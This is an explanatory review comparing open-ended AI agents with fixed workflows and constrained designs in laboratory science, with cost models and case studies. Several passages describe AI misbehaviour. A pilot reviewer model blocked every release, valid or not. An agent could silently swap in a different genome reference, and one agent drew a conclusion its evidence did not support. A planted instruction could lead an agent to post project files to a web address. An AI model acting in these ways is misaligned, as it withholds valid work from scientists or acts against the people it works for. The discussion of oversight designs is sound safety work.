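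People who review records one at a time also need testing. Drapeau suggests checking whether a reviewer under realistic time pressure can spot specific faults, such as an invented reference, an unsupported causal claim, or an altered fact. A laboratory could plant such faults in real reports and count how many its reviewers catch. The count would also give it a baseline. Drapeau believes most organisations lack one because they have never measured the error rate of the human work they want AI to replace.

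## Why do developers choose open-ended agents anyway?

Open-ended agents are harder to rerun, secure and audit than fixed workflows, but they need much less preparation. Someone has to write and validate a fixed workflow before anyone can use it, and for some questions nobody could have written one in advance. Agents can also work around unexpected errors, and they often improve when a better model comes out. Demand from businesses is another reason developers choose them.

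### Questions that nobody planned for

The geneticist's workflow counts variants and compares populations. If one gene gives a surprising result, she might want to know whether a published study found the same thing, or whether a few poor-quality samples caused it. The workflow has no step for either question. She could add the steps, but she might have moved on by the time she had tested them. In the same session, an agent can search the literature and repeat the count without the suspect samples.

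*Agents for Everyone* (2026) describes workshops where scientific curators, who record research findings in shared databases, worked with Claude Code. Across 153 session logs, the agent made 5,816 tool calls, 47% of them to a general command line, where it fetched papers, ran Python scripts and queried biological databases. Only 13% went to a purpose-built tool for looking up standard biological terms. The command line was useful because nobody had to anticipate each request. The researchers classified failures in 75 sessions (49%), though some may have been minor. The curators were partly following set exercises, so the logs are only a rough guide to ordinary research.

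The problem is bigger when a project involves several institutions. According to Shin and colleagues, a materials discovery campaign may span more than ten facilities and take months of manual coordination, as samples move from a synthesis laboratory to an X-ray source and the data move to a supercomputer. Researchers usually write a separate workflow for each facility and connect them by hand. A DAG that must be fully specified before the run can't easily adapt to a new result midway. Shin and colleagues think autonomous laboratories could speed up discovery by a factor of 10 to 100, but this is a projection, and their paper reports no experiments.

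The author of a workflow must also anticipate errors. Suppose a workflow has ten steps and each can fail in three ways. Its author must write 30 branches to handle every failure. If the right response to one failure depends on whether another step has failed, and how, the author must also consider 405 pairs of failures. Shin and colleagues call this growth an "explosion of if-then-else conditions". An agent needs none of these branches, though it may get past an error by changing the method.

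### When a workflow pays for itself

Suppose people spend F hours building and validating a workflow. After that, each run takes c_fixed hours of someone's time, mostly for checking. An agent needs no building, but each of its runs takes c_agent hours. For N runs, the workflow costs F + N × c_fixed and the agent costs N × c_agent. The costs are equal when

N = F / (c_agent − c_fixed)

Suppose, for illustration, that the workflow takes 40 hours to build. The geneticist needs 2 hours to check an agent's run, because she has to work out what it did, and 15 minutes to check a run of the workflow. The workflow saves 1.75 hours of checking per run. Then N = 40 / 1.75 = 22.9, so the workflow saves time overall after 23 runs.

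Suppose checking misses an error in 5% of the agent's results and 1% of the workflow's, and each missed error takes 20 hours to find and fix. That adds an average of 1 hour to each agent run and 0.2 hours to each workflow run. Now N = 40 / (3 − 0.45) = 15.7, so the workflow saves time overall after 16 runs.

| Illustrative case | F (hours) | c_agent (hours) | c_fixed (hours) | Workflow pays after |
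|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking time only | 40 | 2 | 0.25 | 23 runs |
| Checking time and silent errors | 40 | 3 | 0.45 | 16 runs |
| An agent cuts building time to 8 hours | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 5 runs |
| The workflow needs 8 hours of changes every ten runs | 40 | 2 | 1.05 | 43 runs |
| Agent results take half an hour to check | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 160 runs |

A sequencing centre that runs the same analysis every working day would reach 23 runs in about a month, but a doctoral student who needs it for one paper might never reach that number. Only questions that the workflow can answer count towards N, so if half of the geneticist's questions fall outside it, she has to ask 46 before the workflow is worth building. She also doesn't know at the start how often she will repeat an analysis, which is a good reason to begin with an agent.

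The formula treats silent errors as independent, but a flaw in a fixed workflow affects every run. If there is a 10% chance of such a flaw, and finding it and redoing the work would take 60 hours, that adds an expected 6 hours to F and raises N from 16 to 19 in the case with silent errors.

The result depends most on how carefully people check the agent. To someone who never checks its output, each run seems to take almost no work, and building a workflow looks like wasted effort. But if the geneticist stopped checking both systems and the silent error rates stayed at 5% for the agent and 1% for the workflow, the workflow would still break even after 50 runs. Both rates would probably rise without checking, and if the agent's rose more, N would fall below 50.

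### Cheaper code helps fixed workflows too

Models that write code make agents more useful, but they also make workflows quicker to build. In the illustrative case, reducing the building time from 40 hours to 8 lowers N from 23 runs to 5. So agents' ability to program is a weak argument for using them on every run, because an agent can also write the workflow that replaces it.

There is some evidence that building tools is getting easier. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 tools that developers had published through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. Developers package these tools in programs called MCP servers, and the share of new servers that showed signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein did not measure how many hours the assistance saved, and a published tool may contain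 mistakes, so the figures show only that developers now routinely get this help.

Writing the code is only part of F, and it was the smaller part for the photoluminescence tool. Suppose 25 of the 40 hours go to writing and 15 to validation. If an agent cuts the writing to 3 hours and validation stays the same, F is 18 hours and the workflow breaks even after 11 runs. Better coding models can't reduce N much further unless they also make validation faster.

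### What happened in software

Software developers faced the same choice earlier. By 2024 many research groups and companies were building agents that fixed bugs by searching the code, editing files and running tests in whatever order the model chose. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether this freedom was necessary. They built a fixed pipeline with three stages:

1. **Localisation.** The model reads the bug report and a list of the project's files, and picks the suspicious ones. Ordinary code adds files whose text resembles the report. The model then narrows the search to particular functions and lines.
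2. **Repair.** The model writes 40 possible patches, ten for each of four sets of suspected locations.
3. **Validation.** The model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. Ordinary code runs the tests, discards patches that do badly, and submits the most common patch among those left.

They tested Agentless on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems from real Python projects, mostly bugs. The table compares it with four of the agents they listed. The last column shows the total cost divided by the number of problems solved.

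| System | Design | Model | Solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentatBot | Commercial agent | GPT-4o | 38.0% | Not published | Not known |
| Agentless | Fixed pipeline | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 | $2.19 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | Open-source agent | GPT-4o | 30.7% | Not published | Not known |
| Moatless | Open-source agent | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 | $0.57 |
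| SWE-agent | Open-source agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 | $7.04 |

Agentless solved more problems than any open-source agent in the comparison, though it solved only four more than AutoCodeRover-v2. It cost less than most agents but five times as much as Moatless. Several commercial systems did better, and the best solved 43%. Their developers mostly published only the final patches, so Xia and colleagues couldn't check how the systems had worked. Agentless's result was still surprising at the time because it showed that much of what the agents achieved did not require the model to plan anything.

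Agentless became a standard point of comparison. OpenAI used it to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1, and other developers built systems on it. But by February 2025, according to *PatchPilot* (2025), most bug-fixing systems let the model plan. *PatchPilot* ranked Agentless as the best system with a human-designed plan, and noted as a weakness that when every patch fails validation, the pipeline can't go back and reconsider where the bug is, what the patch should be, or whether the test is right.

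A generated test can easily be wrong. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, 213 generated tests reproduced the reported bug, but only 94 of those passed when the official fix was applied. If no patch passes the generated test, Agentless falls back on the project's existing tests. An agent could read the failure and rewrite the test.

Anthropic gave the commercial reasons in *Building effective agents*. Automated tests can verify code, and agents can use the results to improve their next attempt. Anthropic still wanted people to review the code, because passing tests doesn't guarantee that a change suits the rest of the system. Coding agents then became some of the most widely used agent products. The models improved at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the agents' progress came from letting the model plan.

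Fixed pipelines remained in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which presents a group of reasoning models, used Agentless in December 2025. It simplified the search for the faulty code so that the model could devote more of its reasoning to the repair, the step its developers wanted to improve by reinforcement learning. Training only that step gave them one clear objective. The simplification also removed some of the structure that Xia and colleagues had built around a weaker model.

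The usual argument for agents over hand-built structure, or scaffolding, is that people write scaffolding to make up for what current models do badly, and the next model may not need it. A fixed workflow improves only when someone edits it or a better model runs its steps, while an agent with a better model may also choose better steps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded. The software around the model had also improved, so the gain doesn't come from the models alone.

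Switching to a new model can also break a working system. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that some teams keep an old model running because their prompts and scaffolding depend on its behaviour. An agent with long instructions has more that can break than a workflow whose model only fills in a form.

### How much scientists use agents

Commercial demand is strong, but the figures rarely separate open-ended agents from fixed workflows. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, based on a survey of more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025, reports that 57% of organisations use agents for work beyond chat and single-step automation. Anthropic sells the models that many agents run on, and it has used "agentic" for both designs. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 83% of practitioners who had compared agents with other software or human work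 preferred agents, but most of the systems the team studied through interviews followed steps that people had defined in advance.

Stein's data show more clearly that developers are giving models more freedom. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, such as a file or a web page, grew from 27% to 65% of tool use. General-purpose tools that let an agent operate a computer or browser drove most of the growth. Stein estimated use from download counts, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads, so the trend is mostly among programmers.

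Anthropic's autonomy study, from February 2026, is the best available guide to how much agent use is scientific. It covers a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the interface that outside developers use to build on the company's models. Nearly half were for software engineering, and science was among the smaller uses, which each made up no more than a few percent. Counting calls gives extra weight to work that needs many of them, such as editing code file by file, and scientists who write analysis code with an agent may be counted under software. The sample also includes only one company's models, and some calls were probably tests. Even so, agents seem to be much less common in science than the number of papers about them suggests.

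In one group of laboratory calls, agents issued commands to move containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals, though Anthropic could not tell whether the chemicals were real. Claude rated the risk of these actions at 4.8 out of 10, among the highest of any group, and their autonomy at 2.9, which suggests the agents were following fairly explicit instructions.

Developers also give agents more freedom as they get used to them. New users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching for problems, but notes that the shift may happen more slowly in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as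 producing it. A geneticist, for example, might need an afternoon to find out whether her agent chose a sensible set of samples, while a programmer can run the tests on a patch in seconds.

According to another Anthropic study of Claude Code, people who know the subject of a project succeed more often with the agent and recover more easily from its errors, while programming skill matters less. That makes agents attractive to scientists who know exactly what they want to measure but don't program well. Many of them would struggle to build a pipeline by hand, though they are also less able to read the code an agent writes.

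### Tool AI and agent AI

People were arguing about whether AI systems should act for themselves well before language models could call tools. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, in the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but leaves the user to decide whether to follow them. LessWrong's *Tool AI*, a short summary of the proposal, explains that Karnofsky agreed that a general AI agent would be dangerous but thought nobody needed to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, published a list of objections.

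In 2016 the essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons. The first is economic, since a system that acts for itself will outperform one that waits for a person, just as a trading program that places its own orders will beat one that needs a trader to approve them. The second is that agents can learn better because they can choose which data to collect, how long to spend on a problem and which outside software to use. This should make them better even at making predictions, which tools are supposed to be good at.

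One reply to Gwern is that the two kinds of system specialise. A large language model gets much of its ability from learning to predict existing text, without acting in the world, and developers add the agent loop afterwards. On this view, agents will be useful and common but will depend on a large model that is closer to a tool.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the assumption that very capable AI would be a single rational agent pursuing a goal. He thought researchers had borrowed this assumption from idealised models of human decision making. He proposed that general ability could instead come from many services that each do a limited job, such as developing new services. A workflow engine that calls well-tested programs is a modest example of his model, and so is an agent that writes a new program when the engine needs one.

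In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" without goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It could help people plan experiments and estimate the risk of another agent's proposed action. Despite the similar name, it is nearly the opposite of Sakana AI's AI Scientist. The proposal trades some usefulness for safety, and how much it loses depends on how much of science is trying things out rather than explaining data.

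These arguments are about systems much more capable than anything in a laboratory today. They also draw the line in a different place from the distinction between fixed workflows and open-ended agents. Karnofsky asked who acts on the answer, while the workflow distinction depends on who chooses the steps:

| | People write the steps | A model chooses the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **A person acts on the result** | The geneticist reads a table from her workflow | An agent searches the literature and suggests an experiment |
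| **The system acts itself** | A fixed program runs a synthesis on a robot | ChemCrow plans a synthesis and sends it to RoboRXN |

A fixed program that runs a robot would not be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, even though no model chooses any of its steps.

### Does Gwern's argument hold in the laboratory?

In his economic argument, Gwern compares an agent with a system that has to wait for a person. A fixed workflow doesn't wait, because people made the decisions beforehand. It is often faster than an agent, as it was in the photoluminescence test. When a laboratory repeats an analysis every week, an agent has to work out the procedure each time, while the workflow already contains it.

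The argument about learning is stronger. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature that gives a reaction its highest yield. A system that chooses each temperature after seeing the last result will usually need fewer experiments than one that works through a list. But a fixed workflow can do this too, by running a loop in which an optimisation program picks the next temperature until the yield stops improving. This loop counts as an agent in Gwern's broad sense, since it chooses its own data, but it can't change the solvent, search the web or redefine the yield. His argument is a good reason to use feedback, but a weaker reason to let a model choose any tool.

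Agents are more attractive when their results are easy to check. In the break-even formula, the workflow's advantage comes from the difference between c_agent and c_fixed. If a quick test exposes nearly every bad result, checking an agent's output takes little longer than checking a workflow's, and N rises into the hundreds. Programming is close to this situation when a project has good tests, which helps explain why agents spread there first. Many measurements have no such test, and the only way to check an exponent of 1.025 may be to fit the spectra again.

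Even with a quick test, an agent can produce two passing results by different methods. A fixed workflow therefore still has the advantage whenever scientists repeat a measurement to compare the results.

Gwern's argument applies better to the jobs around the measurement, such as writing a workflow for a new instrument or finding out why an old one has started to reject good samples. These jobs are different each time, and nobody can list the steps beforehand.

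## Can an agent plan freely while execution stays fixed?

Developers can let a model plan a job and still restrict part of the run, even when nobody can list the steps beforehand. Recent designs restrict what may run, the order of the stages, the analysis itself, or which results leave the system.

### Restricting what runs

Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026) propose schema-gated orchestration in *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*. The model can discuss goals, suggest analyses and ask questions without restriction, but the system runs nothing until the complete proposed action passes a check against a schema.

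Many agents already check each tool call against a schema, but checking how the calls fit together is new. Strickland and colleagues give the example of a pipeline that loads a dataset, trains a model on some of its columns and uses that model to search for new alloys. Each call can be valid on its own even if the dataset lacks a column that the training step needs. Checking the whole plan would catch the mismatch before anything runs.

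If V is the set of steps in a plan and E the set of arrows between them, the gate lets the plan run only if:

- the arrows contain no loop;
- every step v in V names a registered tool, and its parameters pass that tool's schema;
- for every arrow u → v in E, the type of data that u produces is a type that v accepts.

The third condition catches a mismatch only if the types record the relevant information. For example, the geneticist's plan might combine a GRCh38 data file with GRCh37 coordinates. The plan passes if the schema labels them only "variant file" and "region", but the gate rejects it if both types include the edition of the reference genome.

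After a rejection, the system asks the user a question. In the paper's sample conversation, a user asks for a superalloy with low chromium. The system searches a registry of workflows, the user picks one, and the system asks for the missing fields. Later the user asks for a different way of testing the model on held-out data. The system changes only that parameter and reruns the workflow, so the user can compare the two runs directly. An agent that wrote new code might have changed other things too.

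During a session, the model in this architecture finds an existing workflow and fills in the parameters, much as the model does in the 1000 Genomes system, rather than building a new one. Strickland and colleagues would let a model propose new combinations of registered tools, subject to the same checks, but the sample conversation doesn't include this. Adamidis and colleagues applied the same principle to a single researcher's routine in their photoluminescence tool.

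The drug-discovery system in *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist* (2026) gives the model more room to plan by letting it write the whole sequence of tool calls. Code then checks that every tool is registered, that the arguments fit and that the steps are in a coherent order. If any step fails a check, the system rejects the plan before any tool can change the shared molecular data.

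### The interviews and the scores

Strickland and colleagues based their design on interviews with 18 experts from nine companies and one independent consultant, in fields from food to semiconductors. The experts wanted stable, repeatable computations for anything that enters the scientific record, but they also wanted to try alternatives without rebuilding a pipeline. One chemistry team distinguished "playing with a chatbot" from the organisation's science. A materials scientist said that about three-quarters of formulation work recombines known components with small variations.

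The team also counted themes by searching the transcripts for fixed word patterns. It reports 527 mentions for determinism and 300 for flexibility, but these counts are a poor measure of what people wanted. The largest theme under determinism, with 191 mentions, is integration with other software. The rest are automation, data cleaning, security, domain expertise and safety, and none is specifically about getting the same answer twice.

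The researchers then had language models rate 20 systems from 1 to 5 on determinism and on flexibility. ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated every system five times. The ratings agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 for determinism and 0.98 for flexibility (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This shows that the models applied the scale in the same way, but they could still share a mistake because they all worked from the same instructions and public documentation.

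Strickland and colleagues conclude that no system achieves both high flexibility and high determinism. Two came fairly close. OpenAI's tool calling scored 4 on both scales, and Microsoft's Copilot Studio with Power Automate scored 3.9 for determinism and 4.4 for flexibility. The conclusion therefore depends on what counts as high, and the scale itself makes a double 5 nearly impossible:

| Score | Determinism | Flexibility |
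|---|---|---|
| 4 | The system checks tool calls against a schema before they run | Natural language selects and fills in structured tool calls |
| 5 | An explicit workflow that the system checks before it runs | Free-form language drives actions with minimal constraint |

A system can hardly require every action to follow an explicit workflow while also letting free-form language drive actions with minimal constraint. Strickland and colleagues accept that this trade-off is partly structural.

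The researchers have not tested the architecture they propose, and they call evaluating a working version their most pressing priority. They don't know how often users would need a tool that the registry lacks, or how much the clarifying questions would slow users down. Eight of the ten authors work at Intellegens, which sells software to industrial research teams, and the researchers recruited the interviewees through its customers. The paper discloses this and states that the proposed system is not the company's platform.

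A gate on execution also doesn't check what the model tells the scientist afterwards, so a correct table could come with a wrong explanation. In *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis*, Lee, Jourdain and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a model interprets the request, fixed tools do the analysis and a model explains the result. They tested it with and without an ontology, a structured description of a field's concepts and valid analyses. The model chose tools reliably either way. Its interpretations of the results were 41% accurate without the ontology and 91% with it, but the gain appeared only when the system retrieved the relevant fact instead of supplying facts in bulk.

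### Fixing the stages

Another design sets the order of the stages and lets the agent work freely within each one. Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, used it to study colour centres, which are light-emitting defects in crystals such as diamond. Researchers place them in a cavity, a tiny structure that traps light, and tune the cavity to make them emit faster. No two colour centres are quite alike, and the researchers want to know how many contribute to a signal and how strongly each interacts with the cavity.

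The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives one document about the experiment and works through three stages:

1. **Plan.** It searches the literature, lists candidate physical models and decides how to compare them.
2. **Tools.** It writes a library of Python functions for simulation and fitting.
3. **Analysis.** It divides the plan into phases, writes scripts that use the library, and checks each phase's outputs before starting the next.

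A scientist can read the plan before any code exists and change the library before the agent analyses the data. The checks between phases cover whether the required outputs exist, whether the numerical results have converged and whether the log contains errors, but not whether the physics makes sense. The agent runs these checks on its own initiative, using a structured prompt, so they probably restrain it less than ordinary code in a harness would.

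The agent's freedom helped with the first dataset, which had 110 measurements of how light from a diamond cavity decays. Models with three or four colour centres scored better statistically than the model with two, but the agent ruled them out because they implied light decaying faster than the instrument could resolve. A fixed workflow that picked the best score would have reported too many colour centres unless its designers had thought to include that check. The agent's answer of two matched the laboratory's earlier interpretation and described the weaker centre in more detail.

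The agent's freedom also led to a mistake. It asserted that data from about ten colour centres in silicon carbide did not support spectral diffusion, a random drift in an emitter's frequency. Kleidermacher and colleagues think this drift is a likely source of disorder in that system. The agent's simulations of the drift had converged only for the smallest model, with three emitters, because computing power was limited. The phase checks did not stop it from drawing a conclusion from so little evidence.

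The three analyses cost between about $30 and $225 each and took between 5 and 60 hours. The laboratory had already published its own analyses of all three datasets, and the agent could search the literature, so matching the earlier conclusions is a weaker test than analyzing new data would be.

Kleidermacher and colleagues also measured which stage varied most. They had the agent write 30 plans from the same document and compared every pair with the F1 score. For the sets A and B of items in two plans,

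F = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If two plans each list five candidate models and have three in common, F is 6/10 = 0.6. The averages for Sonnet 4.6 were:

| Content of the plan | Two colour centres in diamond | One colour centre in silicon carbide |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate physical models | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Analysis methods | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Papers the agent opened | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The newer Claude Fable 5 varied about as much. The researchers then fixed one plan for each experiment and repeated the analysis 35 times. For every parameter, the middle half of the estimates spanned less than 1.8% of the median for diamond and less than 0.06% for silicon carbide. This range excludes outliers, and a few silicon carbide runs gave values far from the rest. The estimates for the weaker diamond emitter also tended to fall into two groups.

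The analyses were much more consistent than those in Cui and Alexander's test, where people had fixed the steps but the models wrote new code that changed the answers. Kleidermacher and colleagues suggest that the library helped by giving the agent a common set of functions. A scientist who approves one plan and saves it can therefore expect similar numbers on a rerun. The test doesn't show how much the numbers would differ between the 30 plans. Also, if a plan omits the right physical model, running it won't find that model.

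Developers can also put the order of the stages in code. *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (2026) describes a system for microscopes that measure a surface point by point. A model makes six kinds of decision, including which signal to use and what makes a region interesting. Code does everything else, including choosing the exact point to measure, so the model can change what the microscope looks for but can't send the probe to a specific place. The code scores each point by the model's criterion, multiplies the score by a safety map, lowers it near points already measured, excludes the border and picks the point with the highest score.

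### Letting an agent run an established pipeline

When a good pipeline already exists, an agent can run it without changing the analysis. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) calls this a "fixed backend". The agent writes only the input to established software, such as a configuration file, and the validity of the calculation depends on that software.

*Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis* (Di Bernardo, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to optical pooled screens, which link genes to the appearance of cells. Researchers disable different genes in a mixed population of cells and mark each change with a short genetic barcode. They then photograph the cells and read the barcodes under the microscope to identify the gene each cell has lost. The analysis takes days and involves terabytes of images. The group's pipeline,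 Brieflow, runs it in seven modules on Snakemake, but someone still had to choose parameters, inspect images and deal with failures for every new experiment.

Brieflow-auto is a harness that lets Claude Code do that work. The researcher describes the experiment, answers questions and approves the launch. For each module, the agent tunes the parameters on sample images, and code checks the settings against what the pipeline requires. A monitor then runs the jobs, and code compares the output with quality thresholds. The protocol divides the agent's powers as follows:

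| The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|
| Set parameters within the developers' ranges | Edit the pipeline's code during a run |
| Launch, pause and resume jobs through scripts | Change the quality thresholds |
| Recover from known failures, such as a job that runs out of memory | Retry an unknown failure |
| Propose a fix to the pipeline's maintainers | Guess a fact that only the researcher knows |

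Written instructions were not enough to make this work. Agents failed mainly because they lost track of the state of the run, so Di Bernardo and colleagues moved checks of that state into scripts, including one that determines whether a module has finished.

They tested the harness on five experiments that people had already analysed by hand. The table gives the number of usable cells (those the analysis confidently assigned to a single gene) and their share of all cells that reached a later stage.

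| Experiment | By hand | With the harness | Change | Share by hand | Share with the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denali | 11,083,438 | 11,505,902 | +3.8% | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| Jebel | 1,428,007 | 1,490,127 | +4.4% | 52.8% | 51.3% |
| Kilimanjaro | 2,219,681 | 2,738,567 | +23.4% | 48.1% | 59.2% |
| Mayon | 2,185,534 | 3,042,648 | +39.2% | 41.1% | 54.3% |
| Shasta | 6,764,989 | 8,156,318 | +20.6% | 49.2% | 59.1% |

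More usable cells give a screen more statistical power only if the assignments are right, and Di Bernardo and colleagues note that the counts measure yield, not accuracy. An agent that tunes parameters to keep more cells could also keep more wrongly assigned ones. There is some evidence against this. In the two experiments where both analyses recorded the share of barcode readings that matched the list of known barcodes, that share rose by 2.4 and 11.6 percentage points. Lax settings would more likely have added readings that matched no known barcode.

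The harness may not be solely responsible for the results either. The developers had also changed the pipeline's file formats and notebooks to suit an agent, although the code for reading barcodes and assigning them to cells stayed the same. They say someone still has to separate the effects of the harness from those of the pipeline changes. They also didn't time anyone, but in the two reruns with surviving records, the harness asked the researcher 6 and 9 questions to determine 212 settings.

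Brieflow couldn't handle the more unusual test, a drug screen from another laboratory. The images came from an unfamiliar microscope, the barcodes used a different chemistry, and each group of cells had to be compared with its own untreated group. When a module failed, the agent reported the error and proposed a fix that would keep earlier analyses working. The pipeline's maintainers reviewed the proposals and adapted some to suit the code before accepting them. The published list groups the repairs into 11 entries, and all but one were in the pipeline when the paper appeared.

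Six of the 11 entries are for problems that produced no error message. For instance, one summary added up whole columns of a sample plate instead of reporting each well. Quality checks or an audit caught these problems, so the harness relied on people having decided in advance what a sensible output looks like.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which also has an agent operate an established workflow engine, gives the agent more freedom. The agent can edit the code that generates a workflow, and the software then checks that the edited code has no syntax errors and still accepts its inputs in the expected form. These checks keep the workflow running, but an edit that changes the science could pass them.

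### Restricting what is released

The last design controls which results people may use. In *Structure Before Intelligence*, Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026) put a harness around a DAG. The harness releases, repairs or withholds each output, and only results on its release list count as usable, whatever files the run has produced.

The researchers used two small workflows. One summarises a published table that compares methods of finding genetic variants, and the other simulates two epidemics. Each has one shared step followed by two branches, each ending in an output. The researchers made 60 test cases, which request 120 outputs in total, and planted faults in most of the cases. Some faults altered one branch without triggering a required check. Others corrupted the shared step, and therefore both outputs, or supplied an out-of-date input. In some cases a warning about a fault arrived late,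 sometimes after the release. The faults affected 55 of the 120 outputs.

| Policy | Valid outputs | Invalid outputs released | Validators added | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole run at the first failed check | 48 | 0 | None (all checks built in) | 13.0 |
| Stop only the affected branch | 64 | 0 | None (all checks built in) | 15.5 |
| Fixed rules for recovery | 83 | 37 | 0 | 11.1 |
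| Validate every candidate result | 112 | 0 | 359 | 25.2 |
| Risk model that uses each result's history | 100 | 0 | 248 | 19.7 |
| Validate at random, about as often as the risk model | 101 | 3 | 251 | 21.8 |

The fixed rules were meant to add validators whenever a required check came within half of its allowed error. No result did, so the rules unintentionally tested having no extra validation, and all 20 outputs with a fault in the shared step were released with errors. Validating everything prevented every invalid release and produced the largest number of valid outputs, 112, at more than twice the cost. The total would have been 119, but the harness withdrew seven valid results because a late warning applied to a whole step instead of only its faulty version.

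The risk model estimates the probability p that a result is wrong. Let W be the cost of releasing a wrong result and M the cost of having no valid result. Releasing the result costs (W + M)p on average, since a wrong result does harm and also leaves the scientist without a valid one. Withholding it costs M. Releasing is therefore cheaper when

p < M / (W + M)

Acharya and colleagues set W to five times M, so the harness released a result only if p was below 1/6. If the geneticist thought a wrong comparison was 20 times as bad as a missing one, her threshold would be 1/21, or about 5%.

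With this rule, the harness needed 31% fewer validators than the validate-everything policy, and it gave up 12 valid outputs. The experiment doesn't show that the risk model is good at choosing which outputs to check. Random validation released only three invalid outputs with about the same number of checks, and 60 cases are too few to distinguish three from zero. Most of the reduction in invalid releases came from the validation itself. Acharya and colleagues added the random and validate-everything policies after seeing the first results.

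The same team designed the faults and the validators, so the zeros are unsurprising. Real faults are often ones nobody wrote a validator for. Nearly half the outputs had a fault, probably far more than in a working laboratory, and the risk estimates apply only to that mixture.

### Why the language model added nothing

Acharya and colleagues also ran the harness with a language model as proposer and reviewer. The proposer chose a repair from a fixed menu, and the reviewer approved or rejected results before release. The team tested compressed versions of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B that run on local hardware. These open-weight models are far weaker than the strongest of 2026. Llama and Mistral gave exactly the same outcomes as the harness without a model. Gemma changed nothing under the fixed rules, but under the risk model it reduced valid outputs from 100 to 84.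 Two commercial models changed nothing in a later, supplementary test.

The reviewer had no real chance to help because the harness sent it only results with no unresolved problems and instructed it to approve exactly those. It approved all 846 results it saw, and 37 invalid results were released with each model under the fixed rules. In a pilot, an earlier prompt had made the reviewer answer "uncertain" whenever optional validators had not run, so under the fixed rules it had blocked every release, valid or not.

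The result shows that a model adds little when it can only pick from a short list of repairs and approve results that have already passed checks in code. Acharya and colleagues say the result is not evidence about open-ended agents. A fairer test of a model as a reviewer would show it the data and the method, and let it reject a result for reasons that no validator covers.

### What each design gives up

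A missing GRCh37 file shows how the designs differ. Earlier, the geneticist's open-ended agent could clear the error by downloading GRCh38 instead.

| Design | Restriction | When the file is missing | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema gate | What may run | Blocks the substitute if the data types record the edition | Any step outside the registry |
| Fixed stages | Order of the work | The agent may substitute GRCh38 during the analysis | The same method on every run, unless someone saves the plan |
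| Operated pipeline | The analysis | Stops and reports an unknown failure | Quick changes to the analysis |
| Release gate | Which results people may use | May run with the substitute, but a check on the edition withholds the chromosome 6 result and releases the others | The cost of validation, and some valid results |

Only the schema gate and the operated pipeline limit what a run can do to the outside world, and the pipeline does so only if the agent can't act outside its scripts. If a planted instruction makes an agent post the project's files to a web address, a release gate is too late to stop it because it checks the results after the files have been sent. CaMeL addresses this danger by fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted data, but like the schema gate, it can't verify that the analysis is right.

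The fixed stages leave the agent the most room for new ideas. Kleidermacher and colleagues' agent could add a physical effect that the earlier analysis had not considered. A registry of approved models might not have included that effect.

Developers can combine these restrictions. Brieflow-auto, for example, checks settings before each module runs and the quality of the output afterwards. Restricting what runs matters most in a laboratory with a robot, while one that only analyses existing data may benefit more from checking its results.

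### When a needed step has no schema

Suppose the geneticist wants to exclude samples with poor-quality data, and the registry has no tool for this. A schema gate then can't run her plan, even if the registry covers every other step. If a registry covers a share c of the steps that scientists need, and gaps occur independently, it covers every step of an n-step plan with probability cⁿ. With c = 0.95, that is 60% for ten steps and 21% for thirty. Real gaps probably cluster, so routine work would do better than this and new research worse. Strickland and colleagues similarly say that frontier research may lack tools "precisely where flexibility matters most".

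One answer is to have people add a missing step before the agent can use it. *CyberNeuro* (2026), a system for analysing brain images and clinical data, can run a new tool only after someone has registered it as a validated skill. Brieflow-auto sends missing features to the maintainers. Both keep unreviewed code out of the results, but the scientist has to wait for the new tool or feature.

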